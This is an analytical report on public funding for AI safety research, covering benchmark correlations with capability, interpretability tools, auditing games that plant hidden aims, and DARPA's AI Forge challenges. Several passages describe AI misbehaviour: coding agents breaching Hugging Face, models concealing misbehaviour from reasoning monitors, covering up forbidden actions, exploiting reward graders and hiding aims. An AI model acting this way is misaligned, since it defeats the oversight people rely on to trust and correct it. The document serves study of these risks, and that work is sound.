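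| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Within one field, the result sometimes depended on the measure used. For calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

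The Brier score (lower is better) adds the calibration error to a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers a model gets right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right, while another assigns 95% and gets 95% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero, but the second term is 0.21 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second. If the Brier score is used to measure calibration, the second model scores much better only because it gets more answers right.

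### What a high correlation proves

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence of separate safety work, because a company might get the same improvement by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater scale will not solve. They also warned that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

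A property that improves with capability, such as truthfulness, may still be valuable, and research on it may still be useful. The correlation compares different models, so it cannot show what a particular technique does to one model. A technique that made a model more truthful without improving its general ability would produce a real gain in truthfulness, even on a benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a check along these lines, varying a model's simulated personality to see whether its safety score changes while its capability stays constant.

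The oversight result is the least convincing part of the study. GPQA is a science exam, so capable models do well on it. Oversight researchers use its hard questions to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do, which the model's score does not measure. Ren and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the usual datasets do not separate oversight from general ability.

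A low correlation proves little by itself, since a badly designed benchmark could also produce one. A strongly negative correlation can be more worrying than a positive one, because it means the danger grows with ordinary progress unless someone works against it. For example, more capable models knew more that could help someone make biological weapons. The study did not cover research on Trojans or models' internals, because those fields lacked well-established benchmarks.

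### Later tests of the result

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined 56 benchmarks with 53 models and dropped eight that gave poor comparisons. Their results partly support the earlier study. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

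Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. These tests, and tests of whether models refuse harmless requests, clearly measured something other than capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format often gave similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different things. Some of the correlations in this field may therefore come from the format rather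 than from capability.

The evidence on agents is less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models through tests of agent safety. General knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the correlation moved to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and to +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this pattern disappeared with 18 models.

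These shifts are a reason to distrust precise figures from small groups of models, including some of the weaker correlations in *Safetywashing*. The broader conclusion, that capability improves some safety scores and worsens others while some depend largely on the developer, is more reliable. In the larger group, models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on which company made them.

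### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when safety research also makes models more powerful. Training a model to follow people's wishes probably does this, since most people want competent help. A funder worried about catastrophe would need to judge whether the added safety outweighs the added power.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models an intermediary that arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges them for the extra danger this creates, and spends the money on alignment. A fraction ρ of the money leaks into capability. A flow of money F adds α(1 − ρ)F to the rate at which safety knowledge accumulates and κρF to the growth rate of capability, where α and κ measure how effective the spending is. Above a critical level of leakage, the scheme fails even if the intermediary arranges more deals.

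Kapelko takes ρ from the correlations in *Safetywashing*, which is a doubtful step. Those correlations compare the rankings of finished models and contain no information about research spending. An 82% correlation between ETHICS scores and capability therefore does not mean that 82 cents of every dollar spent on machine ethics buys capability, and negative correlations make even less sense as shares of a budget. Kapelko's model explains why leakage matters, but a funder cannot use it to estimate how much there is.

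*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Spillover from safety research to capability is partly helpful in this model. Safety research that also advances capability causes less delay and takes less service away from customers, so the regulator can have more of it done.

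The regulator must choose a rule before knowing how safety research works. In the ten cases without spillover, the chosen fixed rule left the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best rule for a regulator who knew how the research works. When Gan included spillover, the largest gap was 5.9 points in one main scenario. Learning whether spillover was present removed that gap, but learning whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it. The comparison is more informative than the exact figures, because they come from assumed levels of risk and the baseline gives a 75% chance of catastrophe without extra safety work.

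The two models differ on spillover mainly because of their assumptions about speed. Kapelko assumes that companies are already racing too fast, so any acceleration does harm. In Gan's model, the regulator has promised not to delay progress too much, and acceleration makes that promise easier to keep. A government that wants faster AI would prefer Gan's model and might count spillover as a reason to fund a project.

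### Is the distinction overdrawn?

The Hugging Face incident is the best argument that tools for making a coding assistant dependable could also prevent serious security failures, without any breakthrough in research on hidden goals. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but had not applied them to this test. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The safeguards on its ordinary products would also have made such behaviour much rarer.

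The remedies overlap as well. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, which would also help customers whose assistants waste time on such tasks. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring among the ways to manage both unreliable agents and misaligned ones. A funder who rejected such work because it had commercial value would lose useful protection.

Großmann raises a more general doubt, arguing that nobody can solve alignment permanently because human aims change, no general method can certify a complex model in every situation, and systems that behave well individually can still cause harm together. Even rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. If he is right, safety consists largely of finding and repairing faults for as long as people use AI, which looks much like reliability work.

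This is a strong argument for funding shared tools but a weaker one for dropping the distinction, because a tool that catches accidents may fail when a model adapts to it. Großmann himself cites experiments in which training models against a monitor of their reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour, and others in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. A company selling a coding assistant might reasonably test its monitor on past mistakes. To learn whether the same monitor would help against a deceptive model, researchers would have to test it on a capable agent that knows about the monitor and tries to evade it. A grant proposal that includes such a test is aimed at catastrophic risk, even if the monitor also sells well.

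## Interpretability research for explanation, debugging and detecting deception

Many safety researchers want interpretability because an agent that knows it is being monitored can choose its words but may have less control over its internal activity. A bank or a software company may want it for different reasons, and a method that meets their needs could be useless for detecting a deceptive agent.

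### Three aims and who would pay for them

One aim of interpretability research is to explain a system's decisions to the people who use it or are affected by them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out that the law requires explanations for some mortgage decisions, which prevents opaque models from being used for them. Banks that want to use such models therefore have a good reason to pay for this research.

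Another aim is debugging, or finding the cause of a fault. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, its testers noticed that something felt "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better tools might have let OpenAI find the cause before release. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such tools, but there does seem to be demand for them. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

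The remaining purpose is to check whether a model has hidden aims. Customers have little reason to pay for this, because a model that hides its aims well looks like a good product. Some developers do such checks on their own models. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, expect auditors, certification bodies and insurers to want this evidence too, but concede that the necessary tools and institutions do not yet exist at scale. The case for public money is therefore strongest here. This work is also a small part of the field. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of 2025 research, lists 33 papers on reverse-engineering models and 11 on detecting lies and deception.

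### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's first large programme in this area was about explanation. The agency planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2017 update by the programme's manager, Gunning, lists the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it would fail and how to correct an error. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that users should trust such systems "appropriately". That includes distrusting a system when it is likely to be wrong.

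Gunning's (2016) plan in an earlier *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* included research on the psychology of explanation and two kinds of test problem, data analysis and autonomy. An analyst might have to decide which images flagged by a system to report, or an operator might have to judge when to rely on a drone. Research teams gave people such tasks with and without explanations. They compared how well people performed, whether they could predict what the system would do, and whether they trusted it when they should.

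The results were mixed. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. A complicated explanation could hinder them. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong.

These tests could not have revealed a hidden aim, because they measured whether an explanation helped someone with the decision at hand, and a hidden aim might affect only decisions that the model has not yet had a chance to make. An explanation can also be helpful and convincing but false. Sengupta and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can manipulate SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a decision, so that it credits harmless inputs when the decision depends on a sensitive one, such as race. DARPA had little reason to worry that models would manipulate explanations themselves,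 since the image classifiers of 2017 had no aims to conceal.

### How probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing work

Newer methods examine the computation inside the model. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer.

A hypothetical model with only two numbers in each activation could represent three concepts: Texas as (1, 0), capital cities as (0, 1) and cooking as (−0.8, −0.6). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produces the activation (2, 1), which is twice the Texas pattern plus the capital pattern. A recipe produces (−0.8, −0.6). The first number changes with both Texas and cooking, so it doesn't measure either one alone. This overlap, called superposition, lets a model represent more concepts than it has numbers in each activation.

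A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect texts, label each one as being about Texas or not, and find weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups. For an activation a, the score is

w · a + b

With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the Dallas question scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the recipe scores −0.8 − 1 = −1.8. A positive score means Texas. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers need labelled examples of whatever they are looking for. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

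A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that converts each activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. If f is the list of features and â the rebuilt activation, training reduces

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

The squared term measures the copying error, and λ sets how heavily the use of features is penalized. In the tiny model, a good autoencoder would compare the activation (2, 1) with the three patterns, which gives 2 for Texas, 1 for capitals and −2.2 for cooking. It replaces negative values with zero, leaving (2, 1, 0), and adding twice the Texas pattern to the capitals pattern gives back exactly (2, 1). A person or another model has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and guessing what they have in common. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized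 model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another. Suppose a later layer of the tiny model has an "Austin" feature with strength max(0, Texas + capital − 2). For the Dallas question, its strength is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. If a researcher sets either the Texas or the capital feature to zero, the Austin feature also falls to zero, so the model's answer depends on both. Such interventions test whether a feature causes the answer or merely accompanies it. Anthropic's researchers traced a similar route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in a real model.

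Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used such an intervention for debugging. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm. They traced much of the drop to a single feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. The result is preliminary, and the researchers knew which behaviour they were trying to explain, whereas someone looking for a hidden aim may not know what to look for.

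### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations. The test included jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features worked adequately on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

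The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, discussed the declining enthusiasm for them in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025). He later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

This is good evidence for using probes against dangers that people can already describe. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims, because nobody has a large collection of labelled examples of a model secretly planning something. In principle, sparse autoencoders could find a concept that nobody had thought to label. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that even they may be more elaborate than some tasks require. It used individual neurons without any extra training, and these generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less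 well than trained classifiers.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model could look safe when asked ordinary questions, so a funder worried about catastrophe would want the information gained by examining its internals.

### Looking for planted aims

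Researchers cannot easily test a deception detector on real deception, because they would first have to know which models were deceptive. Instead, they give a model a hidden aim and ask others to find it, which is called an auditing game.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a well-known test of whether teams could find a model's hidden aim. One group trained a model to do whatever would get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, including exploiting their supposed flaws. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned not to admit what it was doing. Four other teams, who did not know the aim, had three days to find it. The three that succeeded had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only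 chat with the model.

Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the training data contained strong clues, so the game could not show how much the tools helped. The game also tested only one planted aim, which is a very small sample.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much more systematic. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

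| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | The model writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | The model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
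| Honesty steering | The tool adds a pattern associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts and did not look inside the model being tested. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined or changed the internals helped somewhat on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. Average success on those models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

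Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigating agent was part of the problem. It sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so other auditors might do better than these figures suggest. But a government buying an audit needs the whole investigation to work, and a tool that works only for experts is worth less to it.

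*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a promising new tool that translates activations into English. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which the winning teams of 2025 had.

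Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed them with other methods. This is more impressive than finding a planted aim, because nobody had deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

The descriptions can still be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that rebuilding an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to recover it. A description with the right gist and a false detail might produce as good a copy as a fully accurate one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims but found that long training could make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

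*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises another doubt, which applies to all the games with planted aims. Researchers usually create the hidden behaviour with a short burst of narrow training, and it is unclear whether tools that find it would also find behaviour that arose naturally. An aim acquired over months of ordinary training could be more deeply mixed up with everything else the model does.

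### Could a clean audit prove that a model is honest?

Amodei argues that behaviour can never show whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model could behave well too. He wants something like a medical scan that would reliably detect a wide range of problems, including lying and power-seeking. Anthropic's goal in 2025 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but he thought the work was urgent because extremely powerful AI might arrive first, as soon as 2026 or 2027.

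In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that current approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether researchers look inside the systems or only at their behaviour. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda still favours investing in interpretability as one of several defences.

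Much of the disagreement arises from the difference between finding deception and ruling it out. An auditor who finds a hidden aim needs to understand only the part of the model that contains it, but one who finds nothing may have missed it. In a discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain.

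An imperfect audit can be valuable without giving assurance. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that an audit catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to about 2.2%. A second clean audit with the same success rate would reduce it to about 0.4% if the two audits fail independently. If both miss the same deceptive models, the second adds nothing. Even a 0.4% chance is high if the result could be irreversible. Researchers would also measure the 80% detection rate on models with planted aims, which may be easier to find than real ones.

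By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers had moved closer to Nanda's position in practice. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That means monitoring misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues.

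Lindsey's reasons also support part of Amodei's case. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Reading what a model writes may therefore become less informative as the need to know its intentions grows. But the team does not consider internal monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence, according to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update. The 2027 goal now looks hard to meet.

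### What a public funder should do

A funder who agrees with Amodei should spend quickly and back several ambitious attempts at full understanding, accepting that most may fail. Universities could do much of this work, since he says many parts do not need huge computing resources. He also wants governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, though he thinks it is too early to require particular tests.

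Nanda thinks interpretability should share funding with control and evaluation, and that applicants should have to show that a new method outperforms simpler ones. His team recommends trying prompts, probes and the model's written reasoning before developing anything more complicated. A programme such as AI Forge, which includes interpretability challenges, could make that comparison a condition of funding. Regulators should not accept a clean audit as proof that a model is safe.

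Some critics would move more of the money to control research. One reply to Nanda's post argued that internal evidence may not convince other people that a model is deceptive. This objection is weaker when auditors can confirm an internal finding with other methods, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The reply also argued that internal evidence does not obviously help anyone use a model safely once they know it is deceptive, which is a good reason to fund control research as well as interpretability.

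Lindsey's update is most relevant to whether public funding would support work that wouldn't happen otherwise. Anthropic already pays to monitor its models and investigate their faults, so a grant for similar tools might add little. Public money would probably make more difference in the long-term research that the leading company teams have given a lower priority, and in independent checks of companies' findings.

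Publicly funded interpretability research can build on tools that companies release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and versions of their tool for open models. A Danish ministry helped fund *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which extends the same line of work. Independent checks of the most advanced models would also need access to internals that the developers keep private.

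## AI Forge, the American programme on interpretability, control and robustness

Few university researchers can study the most advanced models closely, because companies own the models and much of the computing power that runs them. AI Forge is meant to help more of them do so. It grew out of the Action Plan's recommendation for a DARPA-led technology programme. DARPA and NSF plan to fund university projects of up to a year, and AI companies would contribute models and computing power.

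### From a recommendation to a university forum

In January 2026, about six months after the Action Plan came out, the programme's organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. According to DARPA, the participants agreed on the most important research challenges. The agency also consulted the people who wrote the plan. On June 1 it published a report listing fifteen challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and invited universities to describe what they could contribute.

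DARPA took the nearly 130 responses as proof of urgent national demand. They are weaker evidence than that, because a university only had to send up to eight pages about its abilities to be listed as a possible partner.

DARPA leads the programme, with NSF as co-lead. They work closely with NIST's testing centre, which by October had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A Governing Council chooses the projects. Slides by Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, show two advisory boards, one for AI companies and one for national security agencies. The companies are to supply computing power and credits for using their models, and in return get early software, intellectual property and contact with promising researchers. The agencies bring problems and receive demonstrations and prototypes.

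Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum. It issues the calls for proposals, passes submissions to the council and negotiates the contracts. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website, lists the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA among the sponsors.

Some researchers may want deeper access to models than the programme provides. In the first cycle, it offers models and computing through the cloud and does not support universities that want to host them. A team with credits for a commercial model can usually send it prompts but not read its activations, so projects that examine a model's internals may have to use open models.

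### The adoption hypothesis and the claim of neglect

DARPA's stated hypothesis for the programme is that the research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". NSF treats the same idea as the programme's design principle. Both agencies are making the adoption argument here, without mentioning catastrophe. NSF takes part through its technology directorate, whose mission is to speed up important technologies and make the country more competitive.

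The hypothesis would be awkward to test. If a team showed that a popular model was unfit for military planning, agencies would presumably adopt it more slowly, even though the research had succeeded. DARPA says it will judge success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks, none of which measures adoption.

Some people concerned about alignment welcomed the emphasis on use. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a copy of Marge's letter to universities posted on the forum LessWrong, opens with a note in which the people who shared it call AI Forge a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

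DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that the challenges have no immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge wrote more bluntly in a slide that "the market will not solve this organically". The argument is convincing for some of the work. For example, DARPA wants to stop an agent that handles files at several levels of secrecy from leaking information between them, a problem that few commercial customers have.

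The claim is weaker for tools that watch an agent and step in when it misbehaves. OpenAI already monitors its own coding agents, and any company that sells agents has reason to want better monitoring. DARPA also tells AI companies that joining will improve their standing with national security buyers and give them help from leading academics, which some of them might have paid for themselves.

### Sorting the fifteen challenges

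The table below applies the four questions that help to separate reliability problems from catastrophic-risk problems to each challenge. A challenge is classed as mostly about catastrophic risk if at least three answers point to catastrophic risk, and as mostly about reliability if at least three point to reliability. "Rarely" counts as no, "usually" counts as yes, and "partly", "possibly" and "sometimes" count for neither side. The answers are judgements based on DARPA's descriptions.

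| Challenge | Would ordinary testing expose the failure? | Does anyone hide it? | Could one occurrence be very large? | Would a customer pay? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: finding what inside a model causes a decision | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
| Interpretability: tracing failures that develop over many steps | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
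| Interpretability: producing explanations automatically for different users | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Interpretability: auditing agents' plans and actions | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Interpretability: checking scientific work done by AI | Rarely | Possibly | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
| Control: building models that follow intent and ask for help | Rarely | No | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
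| Control: recording where a system's parts came from | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Mostly reliability |
| Control: containing agents that may be untrustworthy | Rarely | Yes, the agent | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Control: correcting agents while they work | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Control: predicting how agents will behave outside tests | Rarely | Yes, the agent | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
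| Robustness: withstanding poisoned training data | Rarely | Yes, the attacker | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Robustness: resisting attackers who adapt | Partly | Yes, the attacker | Yes | Partly | Mixed |
| Robustness: protecting groups of agents | Rarely | Yes, the attacker | Yes | Partly | Mostly catastrophic risk |
| Robustness: protecting models that keep learning | Rarely | Yes, the attacker | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |
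| Robustness: measuring resistance to attack | Rarely | Yes, the attacker | Sometimes | Yes | Mixed |

Four challenges are mostly about catastrophic risk, two are mostly about reliability and nine are mixed. The answers about the size of the harm are the most debatable, because they depend on what the armed forces connect a model to. A backdoor in a translation tool might expose a few documents, while one in a weapons system could kill many people. Changing every "yes" about size to "sometimes" would leave no challenges in the catastrophic-risk group, and changing every "sometimes" to "yes" would increase the group from four to six.

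The challenge on containing agents is the closest to what safety researchers mean by AI control. DARPA wants teams to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, either because it has learned goals that differ from its operator's or because it behaves unpredictably on long tasks. Its two examples are an AI scientist that goes rogue and has to be kept from causing physical or digital harm, and the agent that might leak secrets. A team could meet the challenge by working on either, though only the AI scientist obviously involves a catastrophe.

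AI Forge also covers poisoned training data. DARPA thinks that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from across the internet, and notes that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor. It therefore wants ways to limit how much suspect data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

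By contrast, the challenge on recording where a system's parts came from is mainly good engineering, and any large software buyer would want such records. Before installing an update, an official could see what had changed since the last version, and which parts were written by people and which by AI. DARPA wants this partly because AI agents now write code and create training data for other models, so one model's mistakes can spread to the next.

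### Mission performance and rare disasters

Parts of DARPA's report resemble the work of AI safety laboratories. The agency warns about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. It wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. It also wants testers to look for deception and for goals that change over time, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures, which average performance can hide. DARPA is also concerned about agents that game their evaluations.

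Other passages are about speed and military effectiveness. The records of a system's parts should support a "rapid deployment tempo". Automatic corrections should put an agent back on course, or pause it, without disrupting fast-moving operations. If an enemy takes over some agents in a group, the rest should still complete their main mission.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a monitor flags an agent that is planning supply flights, and nine out of ten such warnings are false alarms. Someone worried about loss of control might want to pause the agent every time, while a commander with troops waiting for ammunition would probably make the monitor less sensitive. DARPA acknowledges that containment involves trade-offs with performance but sets no minimum level of safety, so two projects under the same challenge could balance safety and performance very differently.

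Continual learning lets a model update itself from new data while in use, so it can adapt to an enemy's tactics without engineers having to retrain it. DARPA says in its report that the operational benefits "outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to fix what it calls profound security vulnerabilities. An enemy could feed the model misleading data for months, slowly making it worse or planting a backdoor. DARPA wants researchers to find ways to distinguish such an attack from a real change in conditions, and to remove the bad data's influence without retraining the whole model.

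A team that concluded the armed forces should not use such models at all would therefore contradict the premise of its own grant. Continual learning also weakens other safeguards, because a safety test applies only to the model as it was when it was tested. A funder mainly concerned with catastrophe might have first asked whether anyone could keep such a system under control, and left open whether to build it.

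### What changed in the second cycle

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By October 2026, the website had a second set, with nine challenges in four areas. The new area, AI assurance, concerns the evidence that justifies trusting a system with a particular job. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists each challenge's title and each area's guiding question. These titles and questions suggest the following matches with the first cycle.

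| Area | Second-cycle challenge | Closest first-cycle challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Finding what causes a decision; auditing agents |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Finding what causes a decision; tracing failures over many steps |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Containing agents; correcting them while they work |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Building models that follow intent and ask for help |
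| Control | Control autonomous research and experimentation | None, though rogue AI scientists were an example under containment |
| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Resisting attackers who adapt; protecting groups of agents |
| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Withstanding poisoned training data |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise | Checking scientific work done by AI |
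| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predicting behaviour outside tests; measuring resistance to attack |

The clearest addition is the challenge on autonomous research. An AI system that designs and runs its own experiments could produce something dangerous before a person sees the results, and if it is doing AI research, it could also help build more capable systems. In the first cycle, a team could have worked on containment without considering this case. It now has its own heading, which is the strongest sign in either cycle that the programme takes loss of control seriously. Restoring a system after an attack is also much more prominent than in the first cycle.

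The challenge on checking scientific results has moved from interpretability to assurance. The first report explained that standard tests are of little use when an AI system knows more than the people judging it, or when the right answer may not be clear for years. It suggested combining expert judgement with AI judges, and testing whether those judges are reliable. This is close to scalable oversight, one of the methods the report called for. But DARPA also wanted to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out computer-based research, so a successful project might make AI more powerful as well as easier to check.

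Automatic explanations, records of a system's parts, and continual learning each had their own challenge in the first cycle but no longer do. The first two were the only ones in the earlier table mostly about reliability, so their removal may indicate a modest shift towards catastrophic risk. This evidence is weak, because a team could still propose work on records as part of assurance, and the guiding question on assurance allows for conditions that change over time.

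The new wording is also more military. The word "mission" appears in the guiding questions for control, robustness and assurance, and one of the robustness challenges is to develop AI that stays available during disruption. Availability matters to a soldier whose equipment depends on a model, but for someone worried about loss of control, it is at least as important that people can switch the model off.

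### What DARPA has offered and what it has funded

In its first approach to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA described projects costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher" and expected to make several awards a year. The first call for proposals, however, capped each budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to GovSignals. Computing costs are separate and have no fixed limit, but teams must justify their estimates.

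DARPA's programme page does not list a total budget. Eight projects in a year, each funded at the first cycle's cap, would cost $12 million, slightly more than the maximum that Congress set for CAISSI in 2026. At least seven of the original fifteen challenges would then have no project, so the council's choices matter more than the list of challenges. The council could fund only work on untrustworthy agents and poisoned data, or only work on explanations and record-keeping, and either choice would fit the published report.

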